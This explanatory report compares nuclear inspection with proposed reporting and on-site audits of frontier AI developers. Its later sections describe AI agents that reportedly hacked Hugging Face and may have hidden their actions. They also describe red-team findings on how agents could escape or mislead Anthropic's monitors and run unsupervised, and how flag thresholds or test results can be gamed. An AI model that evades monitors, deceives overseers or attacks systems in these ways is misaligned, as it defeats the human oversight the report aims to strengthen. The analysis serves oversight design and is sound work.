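The discovery came after inspectors found cracked tubes at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, in 2001. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to examine their own tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

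The resident inspectors were close enough to see much of the evidence, but neither the indicators nor their inspection procedures directed them to the lid. A permanent presence works better when inspectors also learn quickly about problems at other plants and are required to check for them at their own. The NRC later added checks for boric acid corrosion to its routine inspections.

### Cuts to inspection in 2025 and 2026

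The NRC is now cutting inspection hours, including those for reviewing boric acid corrosion. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the agency to look for more efficient ways to inspect, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to inspection since the Reactor Oversight Process began. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, these and related changes reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. At the typical site with two reactors, hours would fall from 2,012 a year to about 1,250, though each site keeps its two resident inspectors.

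The NRC's commissioners cut engineering inspections much further than their staff had proposed. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff suggested 175 hours a year. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March approved a 175-hour inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year. In April the commissioners also decided that the NRC would stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security. By 2028 plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

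NRC staff originally proposed, in June 2025, to introduce new indicators for every cornerstone and then cut inspections in the areas they covered. They dropped the idea within months, after plant operators pointed out that the agency could already use existing plant data. The NRC therefore reduced its inspections without getting better indicators. It also abolished the separate procedure for checking the reported figures and moved parts of it into other inspections. NRC staff said the procedure had found few errors, and very few that moved a plant to another column.

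The staff justify the cuts by pointing to 25 years of improving results. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60%. Findings worse than Green were about 70% less common after 2015 than before, and indicators worse than Green were 86% less common. The fall in dangerous events is good evidence that plants became safer, since it depends little on how hard inspectors looked. The fall in findings is weaker evidence, because inspectors who look less also find less. A plant can also have a good record despite serious problems, as Davis-Besse did.

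An indicator that is almost always Green also does little to help inspectors decide where to look. Every indicator worse than Green in the past decade involved a disturbance, such as an unplanned shutdown, that inspectors would have followed up anyway.

The NRC's data are a better reason to keep the resident inspectors. The staff looked at 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% were found because something visibly failed, or through follow-up of events and residents' in-depth checks of selected problems. Specialist inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety produced the rest. The staff also reviewed ten years of inspections of how plants find and fix their own faults. Those inspections produced 972 findings, 12 of them White, and none of the 12 came from the large team that visited every two years.

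The new system relies more heavily on resident inspectors just as the NRC is struggling to keep experienced staff. The NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC plans to assess the combined effects of the changes by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines.

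### Inspecting a state that may be cheating

The NRC mostly deals with companies that want to avoid an accident, even if some of them hide problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a harder task because it must detect whether a government is secretly diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. It therefore treats a state's reports as claims to test.

Most states have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it. Operators record everything that enters or leaves each part of a facility, and the state sends the IAEA regular reports of these movements. Operators also take stock, usually once a year, and compare the result with their records:

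material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a plant that processes powders or liquids, the answer is rarely exactly zero because no measurement is perfect. Inspectors look for a gap too large to blame on measurement error. They also weigh and measure some of the material themselves. To decide how many items to check, they begin with the amount they want to be able to detect. If a store has *N* similar containers and a thief would have to empty *d* of them to obtain that amount, the number to check is approximately

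*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Take a store of 200 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg, which would mean emptying eight cans. For a 90% chance of catching this, *β* is 0.1, and inspectors have to check about 50 cans. They must choose them at random, so that the state cannot know in advance which cans are safe to empty. An auditor who lets the firm choose the sample cannot claim any such probability.

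Between visits, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to preserve what inspectors have already established, which it calls continuity of knowledge. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Cameras watch places such as the pools that hold spent fuel. The IAEA designs its equipment to reveal tampering, and some seals and cameras send it encrypted data, so inspectors need to visit less often. By contrast, nuclear plants compile the NRC's quarterly indicators themselves. The agency will notice if a state cuts the power or refuses to let inspectors in, but it cannot prevent either.

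Inspectors visit on a schedule to check the annual stocktaking, and they also arrive unannounced or at short notice. At uranium enrichment plants, unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls make it riskier to produce weapons-grade material between scheduled inspections. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places to look for undeclared work. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of these visits, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

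### How often inspectors need to return

The IAEA bases the interval between checks on the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn each material into parts for a weapon. It also defines a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Maximum time to detect a diversion |
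|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last column gives the agency's timeliness goals. For spent fuel, a check every three months may be enough, because the fuel is dangerously radioactive and a state would have to extract the plutonium before using it. Cameras and seals can replace some of the visits. The IAEA can also allow longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

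The goals do not guarantee a warning in time. A state with plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, within the one-month goal. Monthly checks would still catch most slower schemes, and a state could not be sure of finishing before the next visit. The agency bases each interval on a rough estimate of conversion time. An AI regulator would have to work out what to measure instead before it could set intervals the same way.

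### Iran after the monitoring stopped

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Some IAEA cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. The IAEA later said it could not restore this knowledge. Inspectors can remeasure a stock of uranium after a gap in monitoring, but counting the centrifuges at declared sites would not tell them whether Iran had built others and hidden them.

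The second break affected the uranium itself. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on the day of the first attack. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

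Inspectors returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stocks of enriched uranium. It had not verified the highly enriched material for five months, although its goal was to detect any diversion within one month. The estimate of 440.9 kg therefore described only what Iran had on 13 June. Even if inspectors regained access and found less, they might not be able to tell whether the missing uranium had been destroyed, buried under rubble or hidden elsewhere.

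## What AI developers report now and what a continuous feed would contain

AI regulators receive much less information than bank supervisors get from a Call Report or the NRC gets from a nuclear plant. California, New York and the European Union ask frontier developers for reports, or soon will, but these are mostly written summaries and notices of serious incidents. None of the three requires a standard set of figures that an overseer could follow from month to month.

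### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have used, or are using, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

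The summaries are due every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law does not specify what a summary must contain, and it gives the office no power to ask for the full assessment or the evidence behind it. A developer could probably comply with a few general paragraphs, provided they were not materially false or misleading.

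Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers file these reports and the periodic summaries through a portal that is also open to the public.

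The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but few events would be large enough to qualify.

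The break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the definition, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state to amend the law in August 2026. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. California would still need to require developers to report what they find, because a developer can monitor its models closely without telling anyone outside the company.

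The public sees very little of what developers file. Incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an annual report with anonymised totals. Large developers must also give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must share those concerns with their officers and directors at least once a quarter but don't have to share them with the state, which learns of a concern only if an employee reports it directly.

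### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The text that the New York State Assembly (2026) introduced in January copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours begin when developers know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they cannot investigate until they are certain before reporting it.

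Large developers will also send New York quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unless the state agrees to another schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines. The reports go to DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Large developers must register with DIGIT and update their details every two years, but the registration covers owners, addresses and contacts rather than models.

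DIGIT can also add reporting requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency, so New York could probably require a set of standard figures without passing another law. The state can charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which would help pay for people to read the data. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, though Illinois will from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

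The European Union's code of practice covers companies that choose to sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta did not sign and must show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

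The code also requires much more detail than California does. Companies must explain the root cause of an incident, the chain of events and the corrective measures. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An overseer can use these reports to check whether later findings supported the company's first explanation.

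The code also requires a report on each model, describing how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues quote this requirement in their paper on internal deployments. It covers some internal use, but only through reports about particular models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company may therefore not have to report on a model it never releases.

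| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | European AI Office |
| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | Description in the report on each model |
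| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main omissions | Near misses, weight theft without injury, underlying data | The same, unless DIGIT adds requirements | Some unreleased models, and internal work not tied to a particular model |

### The data a supervisor would need

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, went well beyond what these laws require. Developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and training objectives. They would also give governments, other participating developers and independent experts test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. The proposal left open whether reports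 should follow a calendar or be due when a model reaches some level of capability or risk.

Charnock and colleagues suggest using both for internal models, with a report every 90 days or whenever a developer's use of them changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the document that accompanies a new model, because a lot of internal work has no connection to a particular release. They would give priority to four questions:

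- Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the proportion of changes reviewed would give an overseer a number to track. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) relies more on numbers. Developers would file quarterly reports modeled on those that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. The reports would include figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the agents did, could only supplement these figures.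 Developers would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

These proposals still leave an overseer waiting up to three months for most figures. A fuller list could draw on all of them and set each interval by how quickly the item can change:

| Item | Source inside the company | Sensible interval | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by each project | Software that assigns work to chips; cloud bills | Weekly | An undeclared training run, or a shift of research from people to agents |
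| Training runs started | Run approvals and logs | Within a day, for runs above an agreed size | A new model is coming that earlier assessments do not cover |
| Evaluation results by checkpoint | Evaluation database | When each set of tests finishes | A dangerous skill is growing, or a bad tendency has appeared or become hidden |
| Internal models and their permissions | Model register; access controls | Daily | Agents can now reach the internet, training code or model weights |
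| Share of agent activity monitored | Records of agents launched, compared with monitoring logs | Daily | Some agents are working unobserved |
| Flags raised and reviewed | Monitoring software; reviewers' case files | Daily | Behaviour has worsened, the monitor has changed, or reviewers are falling behind |
| Changes to training code reviewed by a person | Code repository | Weekly | Models are altering their successors with less human oversight |
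| Incidents and near misses | Security and safety incident logs | Within 24 hours if serious, otherwise monthly | A safeguard failed or nearly failed |
| Changes to safeguards | Settings and version history | Before the change, or the same day in an emergency | Earlier safety tests may no longer apply |
| Staff concerns | Anonymous reporting channel | Monthly, or at once if urgent | A team has noticed a problem that the other data miss |

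A flag is an alert that monitoring software raises when an agent's transcript looks suspicious. The number of flags needs to be reported with the number of transcripts scanned, because a company that runs twice as many agents will probably get more flags even if the agents behave the same way.

Computing power is one of the most useful items, since developers cannot train or run models without it. An overseer who knows how many chips a company has can check whether the reported projects account for them:

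unexplained use = chips × hours available − reported project use − idle time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 16.8 million chip-hours a week. Its records show that projects used 15 million and that chips were idle or under repair for 1.1 million. That leaves 0.7 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equal to about 4,200 chips running all week. The gap may come from poor record-keeping, but the developer should be able to explain it. Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation for material unaccounted for. The calculation would miss chips that the developer never declared.

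Evaluation results are harder to compare. A model may score higher on a hacking test because it has improved, or because the testers gave it better tools or more attempts. Each result therefore needs a record of the test version, the tools, the number of attempts and any active safeguards. The developer should also list checkpoints it did not test, so that an overseer does not mistake a missing result for a good one.

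Low counts of staff concerns and near misses can be misleading too. A company with no concerns on file may be well run, or its staff may not trust the reporting channel. A monthly summary should state the subject of each concern and whether the company resolved it, without identifying who raised it. If only a few people at the company work on a topic, the subject alone may identify the person, so the overseer may have to accept less detail or let staff report to it directly.

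### Narrative reports, indicators and automated feeds

A developer could send this information as written reports, standard indicators or data straight from its internal systems. The format would largely determine what a supervisor learned about a decision such as letting coding agents change training software without a person approving each change.

In a narrative report, the company could explain why it made the change, what risks it considered, and what would make it reverse the decision. It could also include facts that no one had defined in advance, such as a disagreement between the research and security teams. But the company decides what to mention and how to describe it, so a sentence about "streamlining review" might be accurate and still give little idea of what had happened. Narratives also take time to write and are hard for supervisors to compare across companies.

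A standard indicator would show the effect of the change more clearly. For example, the share of training-code changes that a person reviewed might fall from 90% to 60% in a week. If all developers used the same definition, a supervisor could compare them and set a threshold for asking questions. The supervisor could not tell from the percentage alone why it had fallen, or whether the unreviewed changes were trivial. It would also have needed to request the indicator beforehand.

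When an agent's permissions change, an automated feed could send the supervisor a record from the access-control system within minutes. The record would show which agents had received which permissions, and nobody at the company would have to decide whether the event was important enough to report. But a large developer's systems produce far more records than people can read, so the supervisor would need its own software and engineers to interpret them. The supervisor could mistake a change in the records' format for a change in behaviour. It could also mistake a broken connection for a day with little activity, so feeds should include a regular signal that they are still working.

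An automatic feed may still depend on the developer. Unlike the IAEA's seals and cameras, it would normally run on software that the developer controls, and the developer might use AI agents to maintain that software. If one of those agents could edit the records of its own work, even a fast and detailed feed would give false reassurance.

Automated feeds suit facts that the company's systems already record, such as computing use and permissions. Indicators suit cases where overseers can agree on a definition and expect to use it for some time. Incidents, staff concerns and major changes to safeguards also need a written explanation. A supervisor could combine these methods by requiring a short written explanation whenever an indicator crosses its threshold, so that the company explains the change while people still remember it.

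The first version of any list of required disclosures will omit something important. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may treat such a list as the most they need to provide. Overseers could reduce this problem by asking developers to describe, in every report, any significant developments that the standard items did not cover. The answer would still depend on the developer's honesty, but a developer that omitted a known problem could not claim that the form had no place for it.

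### When a company is judged by its numbers

An indicator often becomes less informative once a company stands to gain from improving it, even if no one lies. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose monitoring software gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags any score above 70. It flags 1,000 transcripts a day, and staff review 600 of them, or 60%, within 24 hours. The regulator wants at least 95%. The company could meet that target by hiring more reviewers, or by raising the cut-off until the software flags only 620 transcripts a day. If it raises the cut-off, staff still review 600, and the reported share rises to 97%. Every figure is accurate, but the software no longer flags 380 transcripts a day that it would have flagged before.

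A supervisor who also tracked the number of flags per 1,000 transcripts would probably notice the drop. The list above would also help, because it requires notice of changes to safeguards, which should include the cut-off. The company could still change the cut-off when it introduced a new model, so that fewer flags looked like better behaviour. To tell whether the model had improved, someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts and estimate how many problems the software was missing.

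Test results can mislead when a developer chooses which ones to report. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each of which deceives users in 5% of cases, and tests each on 200 separate scenarios. A checkpoint will deceive in ten scenarios on average, but scores will vary by chance. If they vary independently, the lowest of the 20 will typically be about five, or 2.5%. A developer that reported only that checkpoint would appear to have halved the rate of deception without improving anything. This is a good reason to require developers to report every test result, including those for checkpoints they discarded.

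A developer can also train a model on problems similar to those in the test, which raises the score more than it improves the model's behaviour in ordinary work. An overseer can keep some tests secret or replace them regularly, though each replacement makes trends harder to follow. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few months would show how their scores compare.

Some indicators lose value even if nobody games them. Charnock and colleagues suggest tracking scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research engineering and coding, but note that the best models may be approaching the maximum score. Once several models score near 100%, the test can no longer be used to tell which of them is more capable or how fast they are improving.

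Developers may also avoid collecting bad news. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about pressure to publish details of internal governance. An overseer could respond by requiring a minimum set of tests and asking how much effort went into each, but it cannot specify every investigation a careful company would choose to run.

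ARI would try to reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems by never penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and by protecting developers that correct their own errors in good faith. It would still penalise knowingly false statements. Kolt and colleagues suggest protection from legal liability that arises from reporting. These rules would help, but an honest report could still lead to an additional audit or stricter reporting requirements, and a company that wanted to avoid these would have a reason to stay just inside a threshold.

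It is therefore safer to use an indicator as a reason to ask questions than as a grade. A supervisor should be able to investigate a company whose numbers look good, and should sometimes do so at random. If only bad numbers lead to scrutiny, a company can avoid it by learning to produce good ones.

### Cost, secrecy and security

This reporting could take time away from safety work. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the effort their proposal requires to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, the company could reuse material from model documentation, evaluations and the summaries it already owes to regulators. This is plausible, but they did not estimate the effort required, and they propose much less frequent reporting than a daily feed.

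The work and computing power required would also vary greatly between items. A company can send a daily count from an existing log fairly easily once the connection works. Complex evaluations such as RE-Bench need a lot of computing power and careful preparation. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest reporting those scores after major updates to internal models, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. During a long training run, a company could use short tests at most checkpoints and run the complex evaluations only after large gains in capability.

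Supervisors would also need money and staff. Kolt and colleagues warn that agencies may be unable to protect, analyse or act on the information they receive. The money New York charges developers would help only if the state could hire suitable engineers. It would be better to start with a few items that staff can follow up than to collect more than they can read.

Developers also worry about commercial secrets. Figures on computing use by project could reveal that a company had started training a new model or changed its research strategy. Charnock and colleagues point out that publishing such figures might also make AI development less safe, because competitors who saw a company shift its computing power toward automated research might hurry to do the same.

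Most of this objection applies to publication rather than to confidential reporting. Kolt and colleagues would give information about training only to governments, and might send details of particular dangers only to the agencies that handle those dangers. Companies could also report percentages where exact amounts aren't needed, though an overseer would need exact amounts to check that all the chips are accounted for. ARI would require public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive. This secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor had ignored a warning.

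Sharing data among regulators means more people could leak it, but separate systems would make developers file the same information several times. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel between states. This could reduce duplicate work if states agreed on common definitions and limited who could see each report.

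Security is the most serious of these objections, because some of the data could help people or AI models evade safeguards. A detailed account of a monitoring system might reveal which actions it checks and what score triggers a flag. Charnock and colleagues recommend transferring sensitive documents securely. They also say that details of particular safeguards may reveal many weaknesses, while information about how a company trains models to behave well usually reveals few.

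A feed could omit the most sensitive details. For example, a developer could report when it changed a monitor, which models were affected and how test results differed, while keeping the monitor's settings on its own premises. The supervisor could then send someone to inspect the change. Leaving the settings out of the feed would greatly reduce the damage from a leak, but the supervisor would have to rely on the developer's description until an auditor could see them.

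## How an on-site audit of an AI developer works

In an embedded assessment, evaluators are supposed to get access like that of the developer's own risk staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the first two embedded assessments of frontier developers in 2026. Both companies took part voluntarily. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors its agents. In July and August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The team at OpenAI got considerably less access than an embedded assessment is supposed to provide.

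### Agreeing the scope

The auditors and the developer first agree on what the audit will examine. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, recommend covering at least three areas of internal use:

- **Monitoring:** whether software watches the agents that could do serious damage, whether it recognises harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews its flags in time.
- **Security controls and permissions:** what agents can reach, and whether they can escape the isolated environments, called sandboxes, in which they run.
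- **Alignment:** whether models pursue the goals their developer intends at each stage of training, and whether today's training methods will still work on more capable models.

Auditors have tried only part of this. The work at Anthropic covered most of the questions about what the monitors watch and recognise, but METR does not mention in its public account how staff handle the resulting flags. Anthropic has said it has not extensively tested the human-review stage. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has audited agents' security controls in this way.

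Auditors need to find out which activity is unmonitored as well as how much. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

The scope of an incident audit may be a list of questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes seven questions that the investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, the day they started work. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents’ behaviour.

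The agreement ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did without judging whether OpenAI should have prevented it. OpenAI covered the events before and after the attack in its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

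### Choosing the length and timing

An audit can last for a fixed period, continue until the auditors have enough evidence, or have no planned end. A fixed period helps both sides plan staff time and may make a developer more willing to take part. But nobody knows how long the work will take until the auditors understand the systems, and a deadline discourages them from following up on unexpected findings. OpenAI and the investigators planned two days on site but needed six.

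Even so, six days on site compares well with the time outside testers often get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

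A flexible audit period lets auditors follow up unexpected findings and repeat tests that went wrong. However, the costs are harder to predict, and the auditors and the developer may disagree about when there is enough evidence. They can limit both problems by listing the tests to complete in advance and setting a maximum length for the audit.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers often change their models and safeguards. Auditors who stay can learn the systems, check whether fixes last and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. But continuous assessment requires the most staff and security, and it risks capture. Periodic visits may be nearly as good for systems that change slowly. As at Davis-Besse, auditors who stay also need procedures that specify what to check.

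Anthropic has committed to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and in September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide some of them. METR has also moved toward longer engagements. Its November 2026 study of Anthropic's pace of development used about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

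If auditors do not stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit:

| Timing | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when both sides agree | Easy to arrange; good for trying new methods | Long gaps; a developer may invite auditors when it expects a good result |
| Periodic, such as every three months | Allows comparison over time; auditors can check earlier fixes | The developer can prepare; important changes may fall between visits |
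| Event-based, after a trigger | Sends scarce auditors where risk has changed | Depends on the developer reporting the event, perhaps after harm has occurred |
| Unannounced, within an agreed period | Shows ordinary working conditions; encourages good practice all year | Hard to arrange vetting, equipment and staff time at short notice |

The Anthropic pilot was ad hoc, and the OpenAI investigation followed an event. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Unannounced visits would be more practical if the developer vetted the auditors and prepared their laptops beforehand. They would be most useful where advance notice would let a company improve appearances, for example by briefing staff or choosing which documents to show.

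### Getting access

Before work starts, the auditors and the developer sign an agreement on what the auditors may see, how they must protect it, what they may publish and how they will stay independent. The developer then vets the auditors and gives them laptops, accounts and workspace. It can record which files they open and check what they take away. Banks make similar arrangements for European Central Bank inspectors, who get a lockable room and read-only access to the systems they need.

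An on-site audit can be safer for the developer than giving outsiders remote access. A remote auditor may need login details that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might access the model's weights or remove its safeguards. The developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for remote testing, but the copy would soon be out of date, and the auditor would struggle to check that it matched the original.

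Auditors cannot know at the start everything they will need. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant later requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the auditor the reason. At OpenAI, the investigators could not search the company's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI provided more several times.

### Gathering and comparing evidence

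Auditors can test systems, question staff and read documents. Direct tests can reveal faults the developer does not know about, including in how one part of a system passes information to another. For example, auditors might run an agent that attempts something harmful and see whether the monitor flags it and the flag reaches a reviewer. However, live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The developer can label the auditors' activity so that staff ignore those alarms, but then the auditors could not properly test how quickly staff respond.

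Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts they tend to ignore. Auditors can ask staff where they see weaknesses, watch them demonstrate a process, and sit in on meetings where staff decide how to handle an incident. But some employees will speak more carefully with an auditor in the room, or move a difficult conversation to a channel the auditor can't see.

Documents include agent transcripts, incident logs, safety assessments and internal policies. They can reveal, for example, that the company tested a monitor only against weak attacks. Lawyers may need time to remove personal or unrelated material first. Developers may also worry that a court will later demand what they shared. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

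Auditors learn most by comparing these sources. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every serious flag within 24 hours. The head of the review team says the team nearly always meets this deadline, but according to the log, a fifth of the flags raised on Fridays waited until Monday. The auditors could ask the weekend staff what caused the delay. They could then have a test agent trigger a flag on a Saturday, and time the response.

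### Testing Anthropic's monitors

METR's *Red teaming Anthropic agent monitoring* (2026) describes how David Rein, the METR researcher at Anthropic, looked for ways a misaligned agent could evade the company's monitoring and tried some of them himself. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions, but he examined only some of its monitoring and security systems.

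Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some agent activity could escape monitoring, and an attacker could mislead the monitors about what an agent was doing. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of his finding it. He suspected that roughly 5 to 20 other basic faults remained. He also judged that an agent with the right information could sometimes have started running on company computers without supervision, though such a run would have been fragile. Anthropic was already working on improvements.

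He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but that it was much less likely to catch any particular attack. If monitoring had a 25% chance of catching each attack, for example, it would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attacks:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

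Real attacks might not be independent. As Rein pointed out, an agent could use an early, undetected attack to make later ones easier.

The models of the time were poor attackers. Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked models to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would get 50%. A human specialist answered 12 of the questions and got about 90% right. The test was small and had only one person for comparison, but Rein also found that models usually made serious mistakes when they tried to carry out an attack.

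METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. But Rein said that much of his confidence depended on agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. He expected that misaligned agents trained on all the relevant code could get away with serious attacks. METR's conclusion could therefore stop being true when Anthropic adopted a more capable model or gave agents access to more of its code. By September, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

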